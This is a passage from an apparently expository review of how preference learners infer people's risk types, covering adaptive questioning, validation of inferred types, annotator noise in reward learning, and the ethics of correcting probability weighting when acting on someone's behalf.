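Real people make mistakes, so no single answer should rule out a theory. BROAD gives each theory a set of copies with some of the predicted answers reversed. With an error rate of 10%, a copy that reverses one of three answers gets 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 of its theory's probability. The program draws no edges between a theory and its own copies, because it doesn't need to know which mistakes the person made. There are too many copies to list, so in practice it uses a shortcut:

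value of a question = expected Σ P(h)² after the answer − Σ P(h)² now

Here h runs over the hypotheses. The sum of squares is small when the probabilities are spread out and reaches 1 when one hypothesis is certain.

Ray proves that the expected number of questions is at most 2 · ln(1/p) + 1 times the number that the best possible sequence would need, where p is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. If p is 0.001, the bound is about 15 times the best sequence's number, which is too loose to be much help in planning a 30-question interview. A question's value can only fall as answers accumulate, so after each answer the program can skip every question whose old value is below the best value recomputed so far. This makes the program fast enough to use while a person waits.

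Ray also compared edge cutting with other measures on 1,000 simulated people. When people made errors 5% or 10% of the time, edge cutting identified the right theory more often than choosing questions by information gain, the kind of measure adaptive design optimization uses. At an error rate of 20%, the two did about equally well. Two other standard methods did worse than choosing questions at random. Most of the improvement came within the first 5 to 20 questions. Every question had the same error rate in these simulations, but using Bradley-Terry noise instead made no significant difference to accuracy.

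The list of theories therefore matters more than the choice between the two measures. Both measures also require a formula for each theory's choice probabilities. For theories that can be simulated but have no such formula, *Online Simulator Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection* (2023) presents an adaptive method that is much faster than earlier ones.

#### Which types the participants followed

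In the experiment, 57 people each answered 30 questions. They started with $20 and played one of their chosen lotteries for real money. The table shows the most probable theory for each person.

| Theory | People |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 17 |
| Prospect theory, original version | 14 |
| Prospect theory, cumulative version | 11 |
| Mean, variance and skewness | 9 |
| Mean, variance and skewness, standardized | 6 |
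| Expected utility with a curved power function | 0 |

About three quarters of the participants followed expected value or a version of prospect theory. The 30% who followed expected value resemble the group in Zurich and Beijing that cared almost only about the average payout. Ray was surprised that nobody fit the curved utility function, the most popular model in such experiments. That model may have succeeded elsewhere because the experiments lacked losses or very small probabilities. Without these, someone who follows prospect theory can look like an ordinary risk-averse person.

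The classifications are more reliable for some theories than for others. After 50 questions, the program misclassified 41% of simulated users of cumulative prospect theory as users of the original version. A preference learner can avoid most of this error by merging the two versions, since the program classified at least 94% of simulated users of each version under one or the other. More seriously, it classified 40% of simulated users of the unstandardized skewness theory as expected-value types, so some of the 17 people in the top row may belong in a lower row.

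#### Strategic answers

If future questions depend on past answers, people might lie to get better gambles later. Ray calculated how much a person could gain by lying in a 10-question version. Someone who cared only about the average payout and knew in advance how the program would respond to all 1,024 possible series of answers could earn just 8% more than an honest person. Real participants would have to guess those responses, and each lie would mean accepting a gamble they liked less.

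Ray also gave 30 of the 57 participants extra instructions explaining that the program adapted to their answers and that they might gain by exploiting this. They earned $9.00 on average, compared with $9.44 for the other 27. The two groups had similar response times, and although more of the instructed participants were classified as expected-value types, the distributions of types did not differ significantly. With groups this small, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. The 2019 preprint reports no evidence of manipulation, and *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020), a later version, reports little.

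An experimenter who is still worried about lying can choose the paid lottery from the whole pool, including pairs the person never saw. Lying then can't improve the gambles that might be paid. A rider has little reason to lie to a wheelchair that uses the answers only to serve that rider.

### Active preference learning for robots

Robotics researchers also choose questions by expected information, but usually to learn the reward. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start with a person who has shown a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. The person may have kept the cup away from a laptop but paid little attention to its distance from people. The robot detects which features the demonstrations covered well and uses a narrow prior for those, a flat prior for the neglected ones, and a prior close to zero for irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple.

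The robot then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. Nearly all its uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the most informative pair differs mainly in those features. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on. In simulations, the new prior did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

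The movements in these questions involve no chance, and the method assumes everyone follows the same Bradley-Terry rule, so it can't reveal a risk type as it stands. Its prior would be easy to reuse. A learner that already has a good estimate of a rider's collision cost could keep a narrow prior on that cost and a flat one on g. It would then choose questions for which the two rules predict different answers.

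The explanations are riskier to copy. Telling someone to focus on the distance to a person helps them report a preference they already have, but telling them to focus on the probability of a collision might change how much weight they give that probability, which is what the learner is meant to measure.

### Asking fewer questions

BROAD's participants took 28 seconds per answer on average, so 30 questions took about 14 minutes. Paid participants will put up with that, but few people would answer questions for that long before their first ride in a wheelchair.

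Better questions reduce the number of answers the learner needs. The earlier estimate of 30 assumed that each answer multiplied the odds by only 1.2 on average. Nadia's 5% ticket multiplies them by about 2.1 on average for an expected-utility user. If every question worked that well, seven would be enough, and they would take a little over three minutes. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the learner knows the parameters of both classes and has seven different questions of that quality. The questions must differ because people who see the same ticket again may repeat their answer.

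The learner can also stop early. Before each question, it already calculates how much the answer should improve its estimate, so it can end the interview when the expected improvement is no longer worth half a minute of the user's time.

A simpler alternative is to use one theory for everyone. In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues assume cumulative prospect theory and choose each question based on the person's earlier answers. They estimate three numbers per person: probability distortion, the curvature of the value function and loss aversion. The interview takes about three minutes. In an online experiment, its estimates predicted what people would pay for new gambles significantly better than estimates from a standard fixed list of questions that took about as long. The researchers prepare a table of all possible question sequences in advance,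 so the program only has to look up the next question.

The method needs few questions partly because it also uses other people's answers. It treats each person's three numbers as a draw from a normal distribution and pulls uncertain estimates toward the population average. This improves the estimates for typical users but worsens them for unusual ones. If most people distort probabilities, someone like Ann will seem to distort them too until she has answered enough questions to outweigh the population average.

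Toubia and colleagues note that a mixture of several normal distributions could replace the single normal distribution. One part of the mixture could be centered on undistorted probabilities and another on the usual distortion. After a few answers, the learner would move its estimate for Ann toward the first group and its estimate for Ben toward the second. Each person's probability of belonging to each group would serve as a posterior type probability. Toubia and colleagues didn't test this version, but it would combine a three-minute interview with the economists' classes.

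## Checking that the inferred types are real

Each of these interviews can produce a posterior type probability for the user, even if the population contains no types. Before a system acts on that probability, a developer can check it in four ways: simulate users of known type, predict choices the learner hasn't seen, measure how clearly the posteriors favor one type, and test whether the labels predict choices in another setting.

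### Simulated users of known type

In a recovery test, the researcher chooses the types and their parameters, simulates how people of those types would answer the real questions, and checks whether the fitting procedure recovers the chosen values.

For the Lausanne experiment with three theories, Bruhin and colleagues simulated 240 people, 80 for each theory, who made about 80 choices each. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times, then made the types harder to tell apart. When the prospect-theory people's sensitivity to probability was 0.4 or 0.6 (1 means no distortion), the model classified almost everyone correctly. At 0.8, with the salience types also close to expected utility, it still classified 93% of the expected-utility people correctly, and at least that share of the others. It also classified at least 95% of each type correctly when parameters varied within the types, or when a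 person's errors carried over from one choice to the next.

Each of these simulated people followed one of the three theories on the model's list, so the test shows only that 80 choices are enough to separate the types if they exist. A developer should also simulate populations without types, such as one in which everyone follows expected utility with some noise, and another in which g varies smoothly from person to person. If the procedure reports two clear classes there too, finding two classes among real users is only weak evidence that the types are real.

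Classifying each person separately is much less reliable. In *The statistical power of individual-level risk preference estimation*, Monroe (2020) simulated answers to two sets of lottery questions that economists use for this purpose. Even with only two candidate theories, the standard methods assigned people to the wrong one far more often than economists normally accept. Monroe concludes that the sets need many more questions or a substantial redesign. The mixture model probably does better because it estimates each type's parameters from all its members, so one person's answers only have to determine that person's type.

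Recovery also gets harder as a model gains parameters. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which studies how people learn what others value, tested utility functions with one to nine parameters. The correlation between true and recovered parameters fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine. Tung and colleagues' prospect-theory learner has ten parameters, counting the reward weights, so a developer should test whether they can be recovered from the number of answers that real users will give.

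The simulated users should also cover the plausible range of parameters within each type. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) simulated prospect-theory users with every combination of three loss-aversion values and three exponents, and its method generally gave the highest probability to the theory that had generated the choices. A test that used only Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter values could miss other values at which the two rules produce similar choices.

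### Predicting held-out choices

The next check is to fit the mixture to some choices and test whether it predicts others better than three alternatives: expected utility for everyone, prospect theory for everyone, and a continuous model in which each person has their own g. The continuous model is the most serious alternative. Monroe (2018), in *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics*, estimated how much people gained from their choices in a simulated population that contained both expected-utility and rank-dependent users. His estimates were more accurate on average when he assumed rank-dependent utility for everybody than when he first tried to classify each person.

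A developer can test whether the model describes the population by holding out some people entirely and predicting their answers. A preference learner also needs the posterior to be useful for personalization, which the developer can test by holding out some of each person's answers and predicting them from the rest.

Held-out accuracy can still favor the wrong rule. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, simulated certainty equivalents for 50 lotteries and compared expected utility with Yaari's dual theory, which uses linear utility and distorted probabilities. Each rule had two parameters. The table shows how often each method picked the rule that generated the data.

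| True rule | Counting parameters (AIC or BIC) | Five-fold cross-validation | Minimum description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 48% | 68% | 99% |
| Dual theory | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

The two rules have the same number of parameters but different flexibility. Both expected-utility parameters affect how curved the utility function is, so they partly duplicate each other. The dual theory's parameters control the shape and the height of the weighting curve separately, which lets it fit noise that expected utility can't. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to four fifths of the data and predicts the rest, doesn't fully solve the problem, because the data determine the parameters of expected utility so poorly that that theory's predictions become unstable.

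Minimum description length measures flexibility directly:

description length = −ln(likelihood of the data at the best fit) + complexity

complexity = ln Σ over all possible data sets of (likelihood of that data set at its own best fit)

A rule that could fit almost any set of answers has high complexity, which counts against it. Here the complexity was 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for the dual theory, so the dual theory was selected only if it made the observed answers at least about 26 times as probable as expected utility did. Complexity also depends on the questions. If the stakes hardly vary, for example, changing the utility curve hardly affects the predictions, so models with curved utility have lower complexity.

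Cueva also reanalyzed the certainty equivalents from Zurich and Beijing. Minimum description length favored simple probability-weighting models over fuller versions of prospect theory. This agrees with the earlier estimates, in which the classes differed mainly in probability weighting.

### How decisive are the posteriors?

If many users have posteriors near one half, either the learner can't yet classify them or they fall between the classes. A developer should plot all users' posteriors before replacing any with a label.

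Near-certain posteriors, like those in Zurich and Beijing, are weaker evidence for types than they seem. Suppose the classes have g = 0.6 and g = 1, and a user between them makes choices that are, on average, 1.1 times as likely under the second class as under the first. After 40 choices, the odds are 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45 to 1, and the posterior is 0.98 if the classes started equal. Only users almost exactly in the middle stay near one half. The developer can check how much this matters by fitting the two-class model to the simulated population with smoothly varying g. If the posteriors there are as near to certain as those of the real users, their near-certainty is no evidence for separate types.

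Simulation can also show whether the posterior probabilities are accurate. If they are, about 80% of the simulated users with a posterior of about 0.8 for expected utility should really follow it.

### Predicting choices in another setting

A type should help predict choices unlike those used to infer it. The Lausanne researchers tested this with preference reversals, but both tasks involved lotteries for money. For a wheelchair, the developer could classify riders from money gambles and then predict how long they wait to avoid collisions at several levels of risk. These predictions should be more accurate than those of a model that is given the rider's collision cost at one risk level but not the rider's type.

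Classification errors alone can make a person's labels differ between settings. If the learner labels 90% of people correctly in each setting and its errors are independent, then even if nobody's type changes, only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of people will get the same label in both. Finding 82% agreement is therefore not evidence that anyone changed type.

### Noise mistaken for a type

Suppose Dana faces a 5% chance of losing $100 and can buy full insurance for $15. She follows expected utility with a linear utility function and, when she pays attention, declines the insurance 95% of the time. But she answers one question in five at random, so she declines 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% of the time overall. A learner that assumes she always pays attention could conclude from the extra purchases that she overweights the rare loss.

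A second question separates the two explanations. This time the insurance costs $5 and covers a 5% chance of losing $300. Buying is better by $10 on average, just as declining was in the first question, but overweighting the loss now makes the better option more attractive instead of less. The table uses a choice sensitivity of 0.3 per dollar.

| User | Declines the $15 insurance | Buys the $5 insurance |
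|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, always attentive | 95% | 95% |
| Expected utility, one answer in five random (Dana) | 86% | 86% |
| Overweights the loss, g = 0.78 | 86% | over 99% |

Random answering pulls the choice rate toward 50% on every question, whereas probability weighting pulls it toward 50% on the first kind of question and away from 50% on the second. If the learner uses only the first kind, it will misclassify careless users as prospect-theory users.

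A low choice sensitivity would also give 86% on both questions. To tell it apart from random answering, the learner can ask something very easy, such as whether the user would rather have $50 or nothing. A user with a somewhat lower sensitivity almost always takes the $50, but Dana does so only 90% of the time. The learner can represent both kinds of noise with

P(A over B) = (1 − ε) · Bradley-Terry probability + ε/2

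where ε is the fraction of random answers, 0.2 for Dana.

Noise that varies with the situation is harder to detect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) estimates how people's planning depth, the number of steps they look ahead, changes with the situation in a pedestrian task and a highway task. The measure of this change passed a recovery test in both tasks. But the paper acknowledges that if people chose more randomly near a vehicle, the estimated depth could shift when the true depth hadn't changed. The test couldn't rule this out because its simulated people used the fitted model's own policies. Similarly, a wheelchair rider who becomes flustered near other people may seem to weigh collisions differently. A recovery test for risk types should include users whose noise rises in risky situations.

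### Context mistaken for a person

A rider may follow expected utility when risking money and prospect theory when risking a collision. If the learner assumes one rule per person, it will assign this rider the type that best fits their answers to the more informative questions.

Suppose the answers to the money questions favor expected utility by 100 to 1, and the answers to the collision questions favor prospect theory by 10 to 1. If the learner uses one rule for both settings, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for expected utility, a posterior of 0.91, and the learner will probably apply the wrong rule to collisions. If it instead allows a different rule in each setting, with equal priors on the four possible assignments, the pairing of expected utility for money and prospect theory for collisions gets a posterior of 0.90.

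Cattaneo, Ma and Masatlioglu (2023), in *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend Barseghyan and Molinari's insurance model to include people whose risk preferences vary by context. They cite earlier research in which the same individuals took different amounts of risk in gambling, investing, business and personal decisions. In the original model, each household uses one of two rules for both collision and comprehensive insurance. Their comment adds a third type of household that uses one rule for collision and the other for comprehensive.

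In the insurance example, the third type would follow expected utility for collision insurance and the dual theory for comprehensive insurance. This breaks the original proof, which used changes in the collision price to count expected-utility households, because the third type responds to those changes too.

The new proof relies on a sudden change in how households respond. As in the earlier example, an expected-utility household with r = 0.001 would pay $79 for the collision upgrade and $24 for the comprehensive one. Suppose the insurer charges $79 for collision and slightly more than $24 for comprehensive. Households with r near 0.001 decline the comprehensive upgrade and are undecided about collision, so a small rise in the collision price increases the number that keep both high deductibles. If the comprehensive upgrade instead costs slightly less than $24, these households buy it and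 never keep both high deductibles, so the collision price no longer affects that number.

Adding a few cents to the comprehensive price barely changes the third type's response, so the sudden drop measures only the consistent expected-utility households with r near 0.001. Repeating the calculation at other pairs of prices gives the total share of consistent expected-utility households, and the same method gives the share of consistent dual-theory households. The remaining households are the context-dependent type. Cattaneo and colleagues extend the result to households that overlook some options.

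The proof requires enough variation in prices to find these drops over the whole range of preferences. The comment doesn't estimate how common the third type is. A preference learner can avoid most of this difficulty by asking each user several questions in both settings. The prompt-dependent mixtures described earlier also let the rule vary with the task, but they don't track individual users.

### Rating scales mistaken for preferences

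Some systems ask users for scores instead of choices. Suppose Eli values a 5% chance of the best outcome at 5% of that outcome, and a 95% chance at 95%. He dislikes extreme scores, so on a scale from 0 to 100 he gives the worst outcome 20 and the best outcome 80. He therefore rates the 5% chance at 23 and the 95% chance at 77. A learner that treats each score as a percentage of the best outcome's value will infer decision weights of 0.23 and 0.77, and will classify Eli as a prospect-theory user with even stronger distortions than Paul.

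The learner can correct this by asking Eli to rate the two certain outcomes as well. It then subtracts 20 from each score and divides by 60, which gives weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The correction works only if Eli uses the middle of the scale evenly. Choices between options don't have this problem, because Eli's scores still put the options in the right order.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates a correction of this kind for each annotator:

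score = slope of rater j × predicted reward + offset of rater j + noise

Estimating both numbers from a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each rater's estimate toward the population average. The rater's own estimate gets the weight τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the true variance between raters and V is the uncertainty of that rater's estimate. With few ratings, V is large, so the population average gets most of the weight.

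Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters from the PRISM data. On held-out scores, the typical error was 25.5 points with one correction for everybody, 23.7 with a separate correction for each rater, and 23.3 with the new method. The new method's error was 8.6% lower than that of the single correction, and still 7.6% lower when predicting each rater's later scores from earlier ones. Differences in how raters use the scale therefore seem fairly stable within this data set.

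Most of the gain came from the offsets, which record that some people give higher scores. Adjusting these alone reduced the error by 7.5%. The model ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly with or without the correction, because changing the offset or multiplying by a positive slope can't change the order of the scores. For new users with about three ratings, the method did worse than using one correction for everybody, and it did better only from five ratings onward. Even with all the data, the predictions got worse for 28% of raters.

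For risk types, an offset in the scores does no harm under expected utility, but under prospect theory with a fixed reference point it can turn a gain into a loss. The learner should correct the scores before estimating λ.

### Models of annotator reliability

Other recent work lets choice sensitivity vary between people or between answers. This can keep researchers from mistaking noise for a type, but it can also lead them to dismiss a real type as noise.

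*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* predicts each annotator's sensitivity using a scale function of their age, education, familiarity with language models and other information. The algorithm alternates between improving this function and improving a single reward function for everybody. In simulations with known parameters, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true parameters about 95% of the time.

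The researchers then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. Compared with the baseline group, sensitivity was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used such models directly. All three differences were statistically significant.

These numbers may not measure reliability alone. Because the model uses one reward function for everyone, a group that consistently wants something unusual will disagree with it and seem less reliable. Users who follow prospect theory could also get a low sensitivity if the model assumed expected utility. The scale function gives two people with the same background the same sensitivity, so it wouldn't detect that Dana in particular answers carelessly.

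Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change the sensitivity for each answer. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The sensitivity is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where θ sets the level of D at which an answer loses half its influence and k sets how abruptly this happens. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with D = 0.2 has a sensitivity of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 has a sensitivity of 0.05.

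The researchers tested this on questions that psychologists and others had designed to provoke biases. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, then trained a language model on the resulting rewards. On the larger data set, the model answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 42% before training and about 2% after training with a fixed sensitivity. The method also beat fixed sensitivity on a smaller data set, but that test had only 21 questions.

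The results depended heavily on how often the judge recognized each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four it recognized less than 55% of the time. The annotators were simulated, and every question had an answer that the researchers considered correct.

Choices under risk often have no such answer. If Ben buys insurance against a rare collision, a judge might call his choice a bias and give it almost no weight. The learner would then lose the evidence of how he treats probabilities. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in reinterpreting what people say they prefer. For inferring types, it is safer to keep choices like Ben's at full weight and let the prospect-theory class explain them. The learner can reduce the weight of choices that no candidate rule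 explains, such as preferring nothing to $50.

### When the noise model changes the types

A person's choices can seem to fit different types under different assumptions about noise. In *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making Under Risk*, Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) asked 100 Greek students to make 20 choices each between a safer and a riskier lottery, and kept the 84 who passed a comprehension check. They fitted expected utility, rank-dependent utility and a mixture of the two to the choices, under four models of error.

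Two of these are the Luce model, which is the Bradley-Terry formula, and the Fechner model, which replaces that formula's logistic curve with the very similar curve of the normal distribution. The other two add a correction called contextual utility, which divides the difference in value between two lotteries by the range of utilities in that pair. The chance of an error then depends on the size of the difference relative to that range.

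To test the models, the researchers left out one student at a time and predicted that student's choices from everyone else's. The last three columns show their results, converted to the average probability each model gave to the student's actual choices.

| Error model | Expected-utility share in the mixture | Expected utility alone | Rank-dependent utility alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
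| Fechner | 14% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 65.0% |
| Luce | 85% | 64.1% | 64.1% | 64.7% |
| Fechner, contextual | 32% | 64.6% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Luce, contextual | 6% | 64.8% | 65.3% | 65.5% |

The mixture predicted best under every error model, but only by a small margin. The estimated share of expected utility ranged from 6% to 85% depending on the error model, so good predictions didn't show which rule was more common.

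The most dramatic change was apparently a swap of labels, with both models dividing cautious from risk-seeking choices in much the same way. Under the Fechner model, 86% of choices belonged to a cautious rank-dependent class with a utility exponent of 0.33 and almost undistorted probabilities. Under the Luce model, 85% belonged to a cautious expected-utility class with an exponent of 0.31. The remaining class was risk seeking under both models, with an exponent of about 1.6. The classes differed mostly in the curvature of utility, which both expected utility and rank-dependent utility could represent.

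A developer should therefore refit the mixture under several error models and compare each class's parameters as well as its name. If the share assigned to prospect theory changes a lot while the predictions stay almost as good, the learner needs questions that separate the rules better, such as the common-ratio pairs. Until it has those answers, it can use the mixture to predict choices like those in its data, but it shouldn't rely on the labels to predict what people will do at very different probabilities.

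## Acting for a person whose type is inferred

Suppose a system's questions have made it almost certain that Paul follows prospect theory. It can predict what he would choose, but it still has to decide whether to make that choice for him. Paul would take a ticket with a 5% chance of $200 over a sure $10, and he narrowly prefers a sure $100 to a ticket with a 71% chance of $200. The system could copy those choices, or it could keep his value function, replace his decision weights with the true probabilities, and pick the option with the higher resulting value.

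| Option | Value with Paul's weights | Value with true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of $200 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| $10 for certain | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 71% chance of $200 | 57.2 | 75.2 |
| $100 for certain | 57.5 | 57.5 |

Correcting the weights reverses both choices, so the designer has to decide whether Paul's probability weighting is a mistake or part of what he wants.

### Is probability weighting a mistake?

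In 2001 the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed treating it as a mistake when a professional has to decide for a client. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe their method with the example of a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers violate expected utility. The physician fits prospect theory to the answers and then scores each treatment by

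Σ P(o) · u(o)

where u is the fitted value function without the loss-aversion multiplier λ. The true probabilities P(o) replace the patient's decision weights.

In *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023), the philosopher Johanna Thoma examines the best defense of this correction, which she calls means paternalism. Means paternalism accepts a person's goals and interferes only with how the person pursues them. On this view, Ben is the authority on how much he minds a collision, but a wheelchair that treats a 1% risk as 4% serves his goal badly. The defense works only if the designer can reliably identify the person's goals and is confident of finding better means to them than the person would.

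Both are plausible if the weighting comes from a false belief. If Ben thinks the risk is 4% when it is 1%, he would presumably want the wheelchair to use the correct figure. The same applies to theories in which people perceive probabilities imprecisely but don't prefer to distort them. But a person can know the odds exactly and still give a rare disaster extra weight.

#### The inner rational agent

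Infante and colleagues argue that such corrections assume each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose preferences are merely distorted by psychology. Their example is Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, reasoning power and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still be unable to determine which matters more. If so, he makes no error by choosing the more prominent item, as Joe does. Removing Joe's errors therefore may not reveal a single consistent preference.

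Their example for risk is a pair of choices that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Many people take the sure money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. These choices are inconsistent under expected utility, but the theory doesn't determine which one to change. Savage, who was drawn to the same two answers, wrote that a person who accepts the theory must resolve each such conflict by reflection. The correction uses a formula instead. With Paul's exponent of 0.88 and the true probabilities, the riskier option has the higher expected utility in both choices, so the system would turn down a certain half million dollars on his behalf.

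*The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. A purified preference can then be one that fits the person's other attitudes, with no hidden reasoner behind it. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't settle which of two conflicting choices a designer should keep, since giving up either one would restore consistency.

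Some philosophers also deny that expected utility is the right standard. Thoma cites Lara Buchak, who defends a version of rank-dependent utility as a theory of how people should choose. If Buchak is right, a person who weights probabilities may have nothing to correct.

#### Goals that the utility function misses

In her own objections, Thoma grants that expected utility is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people accurately. She imagines two people who make identical choices, one who cares only about the money and another who also cares about features of the gamble itself, such as the chance of not losing anything. The same prospect-theory model fits both, but correcting the weights overrides one of the second person's goals. A designer can't tell from choices alone which person they have.

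Loss aversion raises the same problem. The loss-aversion coefficient λ belongs in the reward if the user really minds losses more than they value equal gains, but not if the wording of a question made the loss seem worse. A fitted λ of 2.25 could result from either.

Her other objection is that the correction forces people to be neutral about risk when they pursue what they value. Her example is the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally however many he has eaten. Suppose he chooses four cookies for certain over a 50% chance of nine. A learner could explain this with linear utility and g = 0.61, which makes the gamble worth 0.42 × 9 = 3.8 cookies. The corrected system would then choose the gamble for him, because it yields 4.5 cookies on average. Yet an expected-utility user with an exponent of 0.85 would also take the four cookies. Expected utility theory therefore permits the cautious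 choice and provides no grounds for the system to overrule it. Thoma concludes that adjustments will only rarely be permissible and should be smaller than this method implies.

These objections make correction a poor default. They don't show that a system should always copy the user, because copying can mean acting on a mistaken belief or on an accident of wording. A reward model that stores the rewards and the decision weights separately lets the designer see where correcting and copying would lead to different actions. When both lead to the same action, the choice between them doesn't matter. When they differ, the system can tell the user the odds in plain terms and ask which action they prefer. Bleichrodt and colleagues thought that interviews in which clients reconsider their inconsistent answers could reduce the problem. They meant their formula for biases that nobody can avoid. That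 condition fits an unconscious patient, but usually not a rider in a wheelchair, who can be asked.

A designer who sets one menu for many users can't consult each of them. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) shows that the best policy in that case depends on people's preferences, weighted by the probability that people with those preferences make each choice. An option that costs $50 but that only 1% of users choose does less total harm than one that costs $5 and that half of them choose. A type model can supply both the preferences and the probabilities if the designer has already decided what counts as a cost.

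### What the same insurance is worth

That decision matters a great deal in insurance. *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance* (Harrison and Ng, 2016) measures the gain from a policy by comparing its certainty equivalent with the premium. The calculation requires the person's risk preferences and their beliefs about the chances of a loss and a payout. It also works for people who are optimistic or pessimistic about probabilities.

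The household described earlier has a 4% chance of a claim and pays $20 to lower its deductible by $250. The table shows the value of that purchase under different assumptions about the household.

| Assigned type | Value of the cover | Gain from paying $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, linear | $10.00 | −$10.00 |
| Expected utility, exponential with r = 0.001 | $11.30 | −$8.70 |
| Expected utility, exponential with r = 0.0054 | $20.04 | $0.04 |
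| Prospect theory, g = 0.69, weights counted | $24.24 | $4.24 |
| Prospect theory, g = 0.69, weights corrected | $10.00 | −$10.00 |

The estimated net value to the household of buying the cover for $20 varies by more than $14. The largest change comes from whether the designer counts the household's probability weighting, with its type held fixed. If the weights count, the household would still benefit slightly from buying the cover at $23, although it pays out only $10 on average.

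Barseghyan and Molinari found the same sensitivity in real data. When they simulated merging two kinds of car insurance, the average loss was much larger if the distorted weights were left out of the welfare calculation. In *Behavioral welfare economics and risk preferences*, Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2022) also found that the evaluation of insurance purchases depends on how researchers estimate individual risk preferences. They recommend Bayesian estimates, which combine a person's own choices with prior information.

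The type matters in a different way when insurance can fail to cover a loss. Index insurance pays when a measurement such as rainfall crosses a threshold, whether or not the customer has suffered a loss. *Evaluating the Welfare of Index Insurance* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues, 2017) notes that this mismatch makes demand hard to predict. Suppose a farmer has a 10% chance of losing $250. Full cover is worth $25 to someone with linear expected utility and $42.50 to someone with linear values and g = 0.69. If the index misses one loss in five, the farmer still faces a 2% chance of an uncovered loss. The cover is now worth $20 to the expected-utility farmer, a fifth less. It is worth only about $27 to the other farmer, more than a third less, because that farmer gives the remaining 2% risk a weight of 0.062. A system that based its estimate only on how much this farmer would pay for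 full cover would overestimate the value of the index policy.

#### Mistakes relative to a person's other choices

Economists have traditionally inferred people's preferences from their choices. Harrison and Ross (2017) argue in *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures* that if buying an insurance policy always proved that the buyer was better off with it, no purchase could ever reduce anyone's welfare. They instead infer the buyer's risk preferences from a series of other choices and call the purchase a mistake if it conflicts with those preferences.

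This is a middle position between copying and correcting. If a household distorts probabilities in lotteries, the method keeps those probability weights and counts the $20 policy as a gain. If the household buys the same policy but weighs probabilities accurately in lotteries, the purchase was probably an error. The method assumes that risk preferences are stable from lotteries to insurance, at least to some specified extent. Harrison and Ross acknowledge this and say that any method that allows for errors needs a similar assumption. The assumption is risky for a reward learner, since a rider's type may not carry over from money to collisions.

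It also bases a moral decision on a classification that may be too weak to support one. Harrison and Ross studied 193 employees of the University of Cape Town, who each chose between 50 pairs of lotteries and then invested money in simulated funds. They treated people as expected-utility types unless a test rejected that in favor of rank-dependent utility. At the 10%, 5% and 1% significance levels, this put 50%, 57% and 67% of the participants in the expected-utility group, so about one person in six changed type depending on the level used. Participant 22 had a p-value of 0.099, which made them a rank-dependent type at the 10% level and an expected-utility type at the other two. A posterior probability for each type would at least have shown that doubt.

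A large South African seller of investment funds commissioned the study. Many of its customers bought funds that suited their goals and then sold when prices fell, even though occasional falls were to be expected. The firm wanted to test whether better information would make customers more patient. Harrison and Ross point out that frequent trading usually increases commissions, so sellers have a reason not to discourage it fully, although disappointed customers may withdraw their money altogether. Harrison and Ross had no access to the firm's accounts and couldn't say how far self-interest or social responsibility motivated the project. They don't report any misuse of risk types, but the conflict of interest would matter if the same firm held a list of customers who overreact to small chances of loss. Harrison and Ross conclude that economists have to judge case by case which forms of paternalism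 are appropriate.

### Acting when the type is uncertain

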